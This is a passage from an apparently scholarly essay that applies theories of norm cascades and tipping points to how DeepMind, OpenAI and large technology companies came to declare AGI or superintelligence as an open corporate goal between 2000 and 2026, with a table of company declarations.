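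Which states adopt a norm also matters. Some are "critical", because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them or because other states respect their moral standing. Britain and France, which made land mines, announced their support for the treaty in mid-1997. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other states in Africa and beyond. The norm spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

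The figure of one third deserves caution because it rests on campaigns that succeeded, and we can't tell from it how many others reached a third and stalled. The number of adopters can also rise for other reasons. France, Italy and Japan all gave women the vote around the end of the Second World War, and the war may explain their timing better than the number of earlier adopters does. A difference between early and late adopters is more persuasive evidence. No country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but after that countries adopted it without any such pressure.

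Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict where or when they would. Prediction may be so difficult because, as in Granovetter's threshold model, the outcome can depend on the exact distribution of thresholds, which nobody knows until people have acted.

### Tipping in experiments

Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by controlling who pushes for change. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created small artificial communities and tried to overturn their conventions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the participants, in ten groups of 20, earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on a norm, confederates of the experimenters pressed for another. The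 researchers randomly assigned participants to groups in which anyone could interact with anyone else, and fixed each group's share of confederates in advance.

Confederates who made up less than 25 percent of a group failed to change its established practice. At about 25 percent, the practice changed abruptly. This is good evidence that tipping points exist and that a committed minority can overturn an established practice. It doesn't establish 25 percent as a general constant, and Centola and colleagues expect the necessary share to vary with the setting. The result is compatible with the figure of one third for states, because that figure is the share of governments that have been won over, while the 25 percent in the experiment is the share of activists who never gave way.

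The experiment also differs from a taboo in that participants gained by agreeing with one another, had no moral reason to prefer one expression over another, and had no disreputable opinions to hide.

Sunstein describes an experiment that comes closer, by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin. Two weeks before the 2016 American election, they recruited 458 people in eight states where forecasters considered Donald Trump certain to win. They offered each participant a dollar to authorize a further one-dollar donation to an anti-immigration organization. They promised half the participants anonymity and told the others that a member of the research team might contact them, which suggested that their choice could become known.

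Among people who heard nothing about the forecast, 54 percent authorized the donation anonymously, but only 34 percent did so when others might find out. This 20-point gap directly measures preference falsification. The gap disappeared among people who first learned that Trump would win their state, about half of whom authorized the donation whether or not it was anonymous. The economists repeated the experiment in the week after the election and again found no gap.

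One piece of news about what others thought was therefore enough to remove the stigma, at least for a decision worth a dollar and an audience of researchers. A scientist risking a career has more to fear. But the experiment separates private opinion, which hardly changed, from public behaviour more cleanly than any history of a profession can.

### When a prohibition dissolves

The life cycle describes how people come to adopt a new norm. With AGI, people instead became less disapproving of companies that openly pursued it. The two processes have much in common, but a prohibition can fade without a new rule replacing it.

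McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, tried to extend the norm life cycle to cover decay, using torture as the case. The United States had been the most important supporter of the prohibition on torture, but after the attacks of September 2001 its government began to torture suspected terrorists. McKeown calls key members of the Bush administration "norm revisionists" because they presented torture as a necessary tool and reinterpreted the country's obligations to match. In McKeown's view, the American public came to accept torture as useful, and further cases in liberal states could cause a worldwide crisis for the norm. McKeown argues that scholars had missed this possibility because of a "nice norm bias", a habit of studying how admirable norms spread and assuming that internalized norms last.

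In *death to norms* (2012), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other states would better show whether an international norm was in trouble. But Carpenter thought McKeown had identified an important difference between breaking a rule while denying it and arguing openly that the rule doesn't apply. A government that lies about torture still acknowledges that torture is wrong. Similarly, a laboratory that works on general intelligence under another name may leave the stigma intact, while one that announces the aim challenges it.

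*Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019) examined whether states still accepted the norm against torture, how they reacted to violations, whether they complied, and whether they built institutions to enforce it. No state withdrew from any of the three treaties against torture. Few governments formally objected before 2000 when others signed the global convention with reservations, but 26 did so afterwards. The worldwide average on a standard index of torture stayed roughly flat after 2000. No government applauded torture, and leaked American diplomatic cables showed European allies complaining in private as well as in public.

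The exception was a group of forty states that had helped the American programme by assisting in kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing on its behalf. Before 2001 their average torture scores didn't differ significantly from those of other states. Afterwards their record worsened relative to the rest, except among the democracies in the group. Schmidt and Sikkink think some governments took collaboration as permission to commit abuses. When an American official complained about abuses in The Gambia, the speaker of the national assembly compared the country's policies to Guantanamo Bay.

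Schmidt and Sikkink attribute the difference to whether officials expected enforcement. Officials who thought a court or their own voters might hold them to account resisted American policy, while those with less to fear were freer to follow it. *Contesting the international illegitimacy of torture* also found little evidence that, by the end of the Bush administration's term, a core group of states supported its position, despite American power. The norm against torture thus decayed more among participants than globally.

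Scholars may also have been too quick to declare other norms dead. *Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) lists the prohibitions on torture and the use of force among the norms that scholars have pronounced dead. Treaties support both prohibitions, but informal disapproval among researchers has no treaty, court or inspector behind it. If enforcement protects norms, we should expect such disapproval to give way more easily.

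### Permission and obligation

When a prohibition on an aim disappears, people may treat the aim as allowed or as required. "You may aim at AGI" is a permissive norm, under which nobody should suffer for stating the aim. "A serious laboratory must aim at AGI" is a prescriptive norm, under which laboratories that don't state the aim lose standing. The same reform can bring both kinds, as women's suffrage does by permitting women to vote and obliging states to let them.

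A change can spread further when it creates pressure to speak as well as permission. Suppose that four of ten laboratories privately want to announce an ambitious aim and the other six do not. The four have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, meaning the number of other laboratories that must announce before they will. If the change brings only permission, the announcements stop at four. If silence starts to look like a lack of ambition once four have spoken, the other six acquire thresholds too. If those are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, all ten will make the announcement.

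In the donation experiment, the end of the stigma seems to have permitted people to give publicly without obliging them to, since public giving rose only to about the level of anonymous giving. Sunstein's bandwagon, by contrast, ends with people disapproving of those who keep to the old norm, which makes the new norm an obligation.

A practical way to tell whether an aim is prohibited, permitted or obligatory is to see who offers excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms leave evidence in the justifications people give. When the United States explained why it needed to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognized the norm against them. People who pursue an aim must explain themselves if it is prohibited, people who abstain must do so if it is obligatory, and nobody needs to if it is merely permitted.

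### Predictions that could fail

These theories are useful only if evidence could count against them. A norm cascade and a shared response to new evidence can produce the same rising curve of adoption, so the curve alone can't show which occurred. If a cascade led companies to pursue AGI openly, five further things should be true.

1. Support was hidden before the change. Private letters, anonymous surveys or later-released emails should show more sympathy for the aim than public statements did, and the gap should close as people begin to speak. If private opinion was equally hostile and changed only when the technology improved, no suppressed view was waiting for release. A cascade that created new opinions would still be possible.

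2. Late adopters had weaker reasons of their own than early ones. Just as later states adopted women's suffrage without domestic campaigns, later companies should announce the aim with less internal demand for it or less relevant research behind them. The prediction fails if the latecomers were as well prepared as the pioneers.

3. Announcements followed other announcements, especially by companies whose opinion mattered most to their peers. If they instead followed published technical results, and companies that paid little attention to one another moved at the same time, shared evidence is the simpler explanation.

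4. The burden of justification changed sides. Companies that stated the aim should at first have had to defend it, and companies that declined to state it should later have had to defend that. If abstainers never faced awkward questions from investors, recruits or journalists, the change went no further than permission.

5. The aim outlasted some of the reasons for it. Companies that adopted it to keep their standing should hold on to it through disappointing results for as long as their peers do. If public commitment rose and fell with technical progress, conformity was doing little of the work. This prediction also helps to distinguish a norm cascade from an information cascade, because people who copied others for the sake of information should change course once they have better information of their own.

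## The first companies to state the goal openly, 2000 to 2019

Founding a company to build AGI doesn't necessarily make someone a norm entrepreneur, because a founder can pursue a disreputable aim without trying to make it acceptable to others. The people who made AGI an acceptable corporate goal included campaigners for it, investors who cared little what anyone thought of AGI, and people trying to warn the world about it.

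### A name and a meeting place

The earliest companies to pursue AGI openly were small. MIT Technology Review recounts that in the late 1990s Goertzel founded Webmind, a startup that tried to train a kind of digital baby brain on the early internet and soon went bust. He later ran a software firm called Novamente. His biography on the publisher's page for *Artificial general intelligence*, the book he edited with Pennachin, describes him as leading a team in "the development and commercialization of Artificial General Intelligence technology". Novamente was therefore pursuing AGI openly years before OpenAI existed, but it could add little to the idea's credibility, and no large company followed its example.

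Goertzel had more effect as an organizer. In May 2006 he helped run a small workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. The following April, in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Goertzel, 2007), he invited people to a larger and more formal conference, which he hoped would help in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research". He was plainly acting as a norm entrepreneur, since he wanted other researchers to treat the subject differently.

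The organizers worded their first call for papers carefully. The call, which Williams sent to a mailing list for AI researchers (*CFP*, 2007), described AI as a field that had aimed at thinking machines from the start and had turned to narrow problems because the original task proved so difficult. On this account, researchers could join the AGI effort without rejecting their profession, because they were returning to its first aim. The organizers also obtained some official backing. Klein's later *CFP* (2007) announced that the University of Memphis would host the conference in March 2008 "in cooperation with AAAI", the field's main American association.

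The proceedings of AGI-08 list about fifty papers, by established academics such as John Laird and by enthusiasts with plans for artificial brains. The programme of this first meeting included people who worried about AGI as well as people who wanted to build it. "The Basic AI Drives", a workshop paper by Steve Omohundro, was an early argument that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever goals their designers gave them.

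Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that without the conference his book "possibly would have just come and gone", but that the meeting returned every year with more students. He has a stake in that view. The meetings were also small, and the organizers of AGI-09 limited attendance to 150. The conferences probably kept the term in use and gave students somewhere to present their work. There is little sign that they changed the minds of researchers who stayed away, and Brooks was still dismissing the group's output a decade later.

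### DeepMind and its first investors

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It soon devoted itself to preventing an AI catastrophe. Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal, was one of its early donors. Goertzel did some work for Thiel's hedge fund in the same period. He recalls spending a day with Thiel at a San Francisco hotel "trying to drum AGI into his head", while Yudkowsky was telling Thiel that AGI would kill everybody.

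Legg knew both groups. He had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and he had won a $10,000 prize that bore the Singularity Institute's name. But in a 2009 blog post he disagreed with the institute's strategy. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a design it could prove correct, had any hope of being safe. Legg thought betting on a single, highly constrained project "spells almost certain failure". He proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent organization that would back several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. Others would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible.

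Under Legg's plan, uncertainty that would justify caution became a reason to invest. Funding several teams looks prudent if nobody can tell in advance which approach will work or what would make it safe. The plan also depends on someone noticing serious progress in time and having the authority to redirect the team that achieved it. A year later, Legg started a team of the kind the plan described rather than the parent organization.

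Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky is usually credited with introducing the founders to Thiel, who became one of the company's first big investors. Thiel had already heard about AGI from one person who was enthusiastic about it and another who predicted disaster, so the founders probably had less need to disguise their aim from him than from most potential investors. They had more reason to be discreet at academic conferences, where Legg remembers people rolling their eyes at the idea.

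DeepMind's founders seem to have adjusted what they said to their listeners, leaving out AGI when it might cause embarrassment. Goertzel remembers that AGI "wasn't the main thing they were harping on", though Legg and Hassabis would talk about it now and then. Legg was much franker online, where anyone who followed his writing could have learned what he hoped to build. On the last day of 2011 he repeated on his blog a forecast for human-level AGI that centred on 2025 to 2028. In an interview the same year he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, and called it "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

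Goertzel still calls DeepMind "the first mainstream corporate entity to talk about AGI" and "a source of legitimation". Novamente had talked about AGI more directly, but DeepMind gave the goal more legitimacy because of the people who spoke for the company and, after 2014, because Google owned it.

### What Google's purchase changed

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more. According to press reports at the time, the founders agreed to sell only if Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. If so, both parties acted as though DeepMind might achieve its long-term aim, since small improvements to search would hardly have needed a special board.

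The sale gave DeepMind funding that did not depend on its own revenue. In a 2018 email that later became public, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Elon Musk's car company Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so it could have covered all of those expenses with little more than 1 percent of its profit. Google also had computers that DeepMind could use. Ilya Sutskever, who had moved from Google to OpenAI, estimated in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks, from the Google Brain team for its Go program.

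A company as large and successful as Google had paid a great deal for DeepMind, whose founders admitted they were pursuing AGI. Colleagues who still thought that goal foolish now had to conclude that Google had made a foolish purchase. Google was not acting as a norm entrepreneur, however, and nothing suggests that it bought DeepMind to improve AGI's reputation.

The purchase also frightened competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "There was no counterbalance." Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". This fear let people outside Google justify stating the same goal by arguing that they would be safer owners of AGI.

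### How Bostrom's book helped

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out about six months after the sale, too late to have influenced Google's decision. Goertzel thinks the book did a great deal for AGI's standing among technology executives, and that Bostrom "took Eliezer's concepts and wrapped them up in a very acceptable way". Its readers included Bill Gates, Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator.

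Bostrom's argument gained credibility partly because he was a philosopher at Oxford, while Yudkowsky had no academic post. The form of the argument probably helped too. Much of the embarrassment about AGI had come from people who promised to build it and failed, but Bostrom made no such promise. He asked what would follow if somebody succeeded, and executives could discuss that question without forecasting a date or vouching for anyone's technology. Executives who concluded that the consequences might be enormous had implicitly accepted that the project was serious.

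Bostrom is harder to classify as a norm entrepreneur than Goertzel is. He repeated Nilsson's complaint about the field's concern for respectability, but he wanted people to take the danger seriously, and some of his most powerful readers responded by founding a laboratory.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private and in public

The emails OpenAI's founders sent each other show more clearly than any interview how they talked about the goal in private. Many became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which a federal jury sided with Altman in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI published others in its own defence. Both sides had reason to select emails that helped them, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

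On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he told Musk that the project's mission would be to build "the first general AI" and use it to serve individuals. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

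The public announcement in December was much milder. OpenAI (2015) stated its goal as "to advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". The founders did not use the term "AGI", but wrote that it was hard to predict when "human-level AI might come within reach" and that, when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that put everyone's interests above its own. Readers could take this as a plan to be present when somebody built human-level AI, rather than to build it. Fortune (2015) presented the new organization mainly as a response to the commercial interests that guided most AI research.

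The emails show that OpenAI's founders held back their aim in public, but they don't show how far fear of ridicule was the reason. The founders certainly wrote with researchers in mind. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Musk in November 2015 that the message should mostly appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". But in the same email he offered to broadcast "a stronger message if it feels right", which suggests he wasn't afraid of ridicule. He also wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely, and a claim to be building the first general AI would have made that harder.

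The moral reason, by contrast, was prominent from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's launch text on the day it appeared, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's current copy omits the word "safely".

Within about two years, OpenAI was publicly stating that its goal was AGI, before it had published its Charter. On an undated mission page, probably from 2017, it described itself as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence" and said its mission was "to build safe AGI".

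Between the launch and that page, the founders had become more confident. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that Sutskever told Musk in February 2016, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". In July 2017 he sent an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now believed that enough computing power would let researchers find them, and that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He also wrongly expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His confidence shaped the company's plans, even though the evidence may not have justified it.

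Some of the old embarrassment about AGI remained, even in private. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because it "seemed so hubristic". This reluctance had nearly led them to accept terms that they feared could give one man absolute control over AGI.

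### The Charter

By early 2018 OpenAI needed far more money, and talking about AGI helped to raise it. In a January email, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen" within ten years. He said those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The goal that had put Legg on the "lunatic fringe" in the early 2000s had become part of a fundraising pitch. Brockman also wrote that he considered "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool.

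About ten weeks later, OpenAI published its Charter, which used the abbreviation "AGI" twelve times in roughly one page. The week before, Altman had sent Musk a draft that defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine". The published version dropped "creative", so the definition also covered routine jobs.

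In the Charter, OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was hard to enforce, because OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself judge whether a rival was "value-aligned". But it made OpenAI's ambition easier to defend, because the company looked less as if it simply wanted to win.

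In another passage, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". On this view, a responsible organization that worries about AGI ought to build advanced systems, which is a stronger claim than saying it may build them. The argument did not bind anyone else in 2018.

Outsiders noticed the change of tone. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI", which it said some people saw as the Holy Grail and others as Pandora's box.

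### Did the people who warned about AGI help its builders?

Yudkowsky wanted powerful people to take the danger of AGI seriously, but several of them made building it a goal. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had certainly got "many of us interested in AGI". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, similarly accuses those most vocal about existential risk of having done "as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone.

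Altman's remark was a social media post about a prominent critic, and he may have enjoyed the irony. The actions of those who warned about AI are stronger evidence for the idea. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Thiel, who was later among OpenAI's first donors. Many engineers at leading AI companies grew up reading Yudkowsky online. By late 2023, Thiel had become uneasy about this influence. According to the reporter Keach Hagey, he told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

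The warnings also helped people who wanted to build AGI but feared looking greedy or deluded. Warning that a machine could kill everyone implied that somebody could build it and that nothing else mattered as much. That made it easy to conclude that careful people had better build it first, as Altman had by May 2015. In his 2011 interview, Legg thought awareness of the risks was too low, but he also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

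The argument that people who warned about AGI had little influence rests on advances in the technology. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* why they took AGI seriously, without mentioning Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They wrote that since 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made sustained progress in many fields with a small set of simple tools. Sutskever, who had worked on deep learning for 16 years, recalled that as it grew more powerful, he realized AGI might arrive in his lifetime. The history of Novamente also supports the argument. Before 2012, Goertzel had stated the goal, named the field and given its researchers a place to meet, but no large company joined him. Legg also wanted to build AGI long before he met Thiel.

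But good results in deep learning cannot be the whole explanation, because other laboratories had them too. Google Brain had far more processors than DeepMind, by Sutskever's estimate, but its founder thought AGI was loony. Facebook also had a strong laboratory, but in 2016 Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical". Neither laboratory made AGI its public mission in these years. The two that did, DeepMind and OpenAI, had founders or early backers who had spent time with the people giving the warnings. Two laboratories are a small sample, and people already drawn to AGI may have sought out others who took it seriously. Still, the comparison suggests that technical progress made AGI believable, while the people giving the warnings influenced who stated the goal first and provided a respectable reason for stating it.

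Yudkowsky therefore fits the idea of a norm entrepreneur in his motives and methods but not in his results. He acted from conviction, relied on persuasion and built an organization to spread his ideas. He did help weaken the stigma on talking about AGI, but his audience accepted his premise and then drew the opposite conclusion, an outcome the theory explains less well.

### Microsoft's billion

OpenAI had not raised enough money by making a moral case. In 2015, Musk had insisted that it announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from all other donors. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with any further profit going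 to the nonprofit. When it announced this structure, OpenAI said it was excited about AGI and concerned that AGI could cause rapid and harmful change.

On 22 July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and agreed to build supercomputers with it. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the money was "to support us building artificial general intelligence". It imagined this as a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, and justified the ambition by listing one advance for each year since 2012, from image recognition to writing text.

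Microsoft (2019) stated in its own release that the partnership would "power OpenAI's efforts to create artificial general intelligence". Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke only of "AI", which he wanted to "democratize". Microsoft did attribute to both companies a "vision" of AGI working with people on problems such as climate change. But OpenAI was doing the research aimed at AGI, so Microsoft was not quite openly pursuing AGI itself.

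Microsoft had reason to invest even if it did not believe in AGI. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in investing, with a capped return if OpenAI produced "some semblance of money-making AGI", and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". Zilis did not name them, and Microsoft's motives may have been different, but Microsoft was also gaining a customer. OpenAI's founders had created it as a counterweight to Google, yet it had been running its experiments on Google's computers. Altman had been working since at least December 2018 to move them to Microsoft's.

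## How the goal spread among large companies, 2019 to 2026

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it funded another organization's AGI research but did not make AGI a goal of its own laboratories. No other large technology company had adopted that goal in its own name either, although Google owned DeepMind. By the end of 2025, at least four, and perhaps seven, had done so, depending on how strictly one reads their statements.

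Dating the change requires a fixed list of companies and a fixed rule. The list here has twelve companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia from the United States; Alibaba, the search company Baidu, TikTok's creator ByteDance and WeChat's owner Tencent from China; and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI because their founders set them up to build very advanced AI, so their statements can't show an established business changing its aims.

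A company counts as an adopter from the date of its first official statement that meets the definition of open pursuit. The statement can use a phrase that plainly means AGI, such as "general AI", instead of the term itself.

### From ChatGPT to Meta's announcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and five months later Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Kahn (2024) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that Google was trying to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI, which had released a capable chatbot first. Google wanted to build stronger models and turn them into products much faster.

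On 20 April 2023, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote to staff that the new unit, Google DeepMind, would ensure the "bold and responsible development of general AI". DeepMind had stated this aim for years, and now the head of its parent company had too. Pichai mentioned it in half a sentence of a note about a reorganization and did not argue that general AI was possible.

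A month earlier, Microsoft researchers had published a paper that found "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. The paper assessed another company's model, so it doesn't count as Microsoft adopting AGI as a goal.

In a video posted on 18 January 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence". He also moved the company's research laboratory, FAIR, closer to the group that built its AI products. VentureBeat reported the announcement as a plan for open-source AGI, although it quoted Zuckerberg as saying "general intelligence".

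Two weeks later, Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason for pursuing general intelligence. In the earnings call transcript published by Meta (2024), he said he had once thought that building social and commercial tools would require solving only "a subset of AI's challenges". He now believed that Meta's models would have to reason, plan, write code and remember, so general intelligence would be "the theme of our product work" as well as of its research.

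Zuckerberg also told investors that FAIR had been working on general intelligence for more than a decade. But as Kahn remembers it, Meta's product teams had mostly wanted special-purpose AI, for jobs such as tagging friends in photos and removing fake accounts. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, thought AGI might be possible eventually but was a long way off. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" that distracted people from more concrete problems.

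The two accounts are partly compatible, since FAIR did study learning and planning in general terms. But Zuckerberg had a reason to present a new aim as an old one, because he then didn't have to explain why the company's leaders had recently made fun of it. The organizers of the first AGI conference had similarly described their project as a return to the field's beginnings.

The press mostly treated Meta's announcement as an entry into a contest. Axios' *AI+* (2024) reported that Meta had joined Google and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI in seeking "the AI industry's holy grail", but Fortune (2024) called general intelligence a "still unproven concept". Zuckerberg had told The Verge that he was talking about general intelligence partly to attract researchers.

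### Amazon, SoftBank and two Chinese companies

Amazon adopted the term mainly through the names of its teams. In the summer of 2023 it put Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for its Alexa voice assistant, in charge of a central group building large models, and "artificial general intelligence" became part of his title. In December 2024 it announced the Amazon AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, which it said would make useful AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in software or the physical world. A year later, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, combined the AGI organization with its chip design and quantum computing teams.

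Amazon's classification as a company pursuing AGI is doubtful. Its use of the term in a senior executive's title suggests that it doesn't consider AGI disreputable, but it may have chosen the name to keep up with competitors. Its stated aim of building useful agents is also much narrower than building a machine that can do nearly all cognitive work.

At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, Masayoshi Son said he believed he had been born to realize artificial superintelligence, and that he was completely serious. SoftBank mostly invests in other businesses, so he may have been describing what he wanted it to finance rather than the aim of its own research.

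On an earnings call on 20 February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company's primary aim in AI was to pursue AGI. At Alibaba's cloud conference that September, he described AGI as a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. He set out three stages, in which AI would first learn from people, then act to assist them, and finally improve itself and surpass them.

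In January 2025 Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance had started Seed Edge, a project for long-term research towards AGI. ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, gave the project's researchers more time and a separate way of assessing their work. Because this was one team's project, it is unclear whether the company as a whole had adopted the aim, so ByteDance's coding is also doubtful.

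### Two superintelligence teams

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told Meta's employees in a memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that the company's AI groups would form Meta Superintelligence Labs. This was less than eighteen months after Meta first declared general intelligence its aim, and the company had not announced achieving that aim. A month after the memo, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

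Microsoft aimed directly for superintelligence rather than AGI. On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced on the company's website a new team to pursue what he called "Humanist Superintelligence", very advanced AI that would remain under human control and serve people. In the same post, he rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

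Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI independently. New terms lifted the restriction, and Suleyman announced the team nine days later. Social disapproval therefore cannot explain Microsoft's earlier silence, and the late announcement is not evidence that the company adopted the goal late.

### The record by company and by year

The table lists each company's first declaration in date order. It is based on widely reported statements, so it may omit a speech or filing that would add a company or change a date, especially for the Chinese companies and for 2026.

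| Company | First date | Wording or act | Source | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 20 April 2023 | "bold and responsible development of general AI" | Pichai's note to staff | Clear |
| Meta | 18 January 2024 | "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence" | Zuckerberg, quoted by VentureBeat | Clear |
| SoftBank | 21 June 2024 | Son says he was born to realize artificial superintelligence | Shareholders' meeting | Doubtful: mainly an investor |
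| Amazon | December 2024 | Opens the "AGI SF Lab" | Company announcement | Doubtful: a name, with a narrower stated aim |
| ByteDance | January 2025 | Starts Seed Edge for long-term AGI research | Chinese press reports | Doubtful: one team's programme |
| Alibaba | 20 February 2025 | Wu names AGI as the foremost aim in AI | Earnings call | Clear |
| Microsoft | 6 November 2025 | "Humanist Superintelligence" | Suleyman's post on the company's website | Clear |
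| Apple, Baidu, IBM, Nvidia, Tencent | None known | | | No declaration |

| Year | Clear adopters | Doubtful adopters | Running total, clear only | Running total, with doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | Alphabet | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | Meta | Amazon, SoftBank | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | Alibaba, Microsoft | ByteDance | 4 | 7 |
| 2026 | None known | None known | 4 | 7 |

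Some of these dates depend on how one applies the rule. If DeepMind's statements counted as Alphabet's, Alphabet would have been an adopter well before ChatGPT. If only the exact terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" counted, Zuckerberg's January 2024 caption would not qualify, and his June 2025 memo would be a safer date for Meta. If an executive's title were enough, Amazon's date would move to 2023. Declarations would still be concentrated between 2023 and 2025 under any of these changes. But with only twelve companies, the shape of the curve is weak evidence about what caused the goal to spread.

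### Companies that did not declare the aim

Under Section 3's test, an aim has become obligatory if people who don't pursue it have to make excuses. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, came closest to making one. On The Verge's podcast in December 2025, he put the chance of current technology leading to AGI at zero to one percent. He also doubted that the companies building enormous data centres could earn their money back, though he expected existing AI to be very valuable to businesses. He was mostly explaining why IBM had not joined the spending, and he sounded more critical of the other companies than apologetic.

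IBM discusses AGI openly. It writes in its explainer on the subject that progress towards human-like intelligence "proved elusive" while researchers did much better with machines for specific tasks, such as chess and medical diagnosis. This account suits IBM's business of selling specialized tools to companies.

Apple faced many more questions about AI than IBM did, but they were about its products. In March 2025 it postponed a more personal version of its assistant, Siri, and journalists and investors spent much of the year asking why it had fallen behind. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support new Apple features. Apple could therefore respond to its critics by buying a better model, without having to say whether it wanted to build AGI.

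Apple researchers also added to the doubts about language models with a paper published in June 2025. They tested models designed for step-by-step reasoning on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became complex enough. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* cites the paper as concluding that language models are probably incapable of reaching AGI, a broader claim than the paper's finding.

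Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, but he did not criticize the goal. Tencent's leaders mostly presented AI as a way to improve games, advertising and WeChat. Nvidia's Jensen Huang talked about AGI often, but as a supplier to the laboratories trying to build it.

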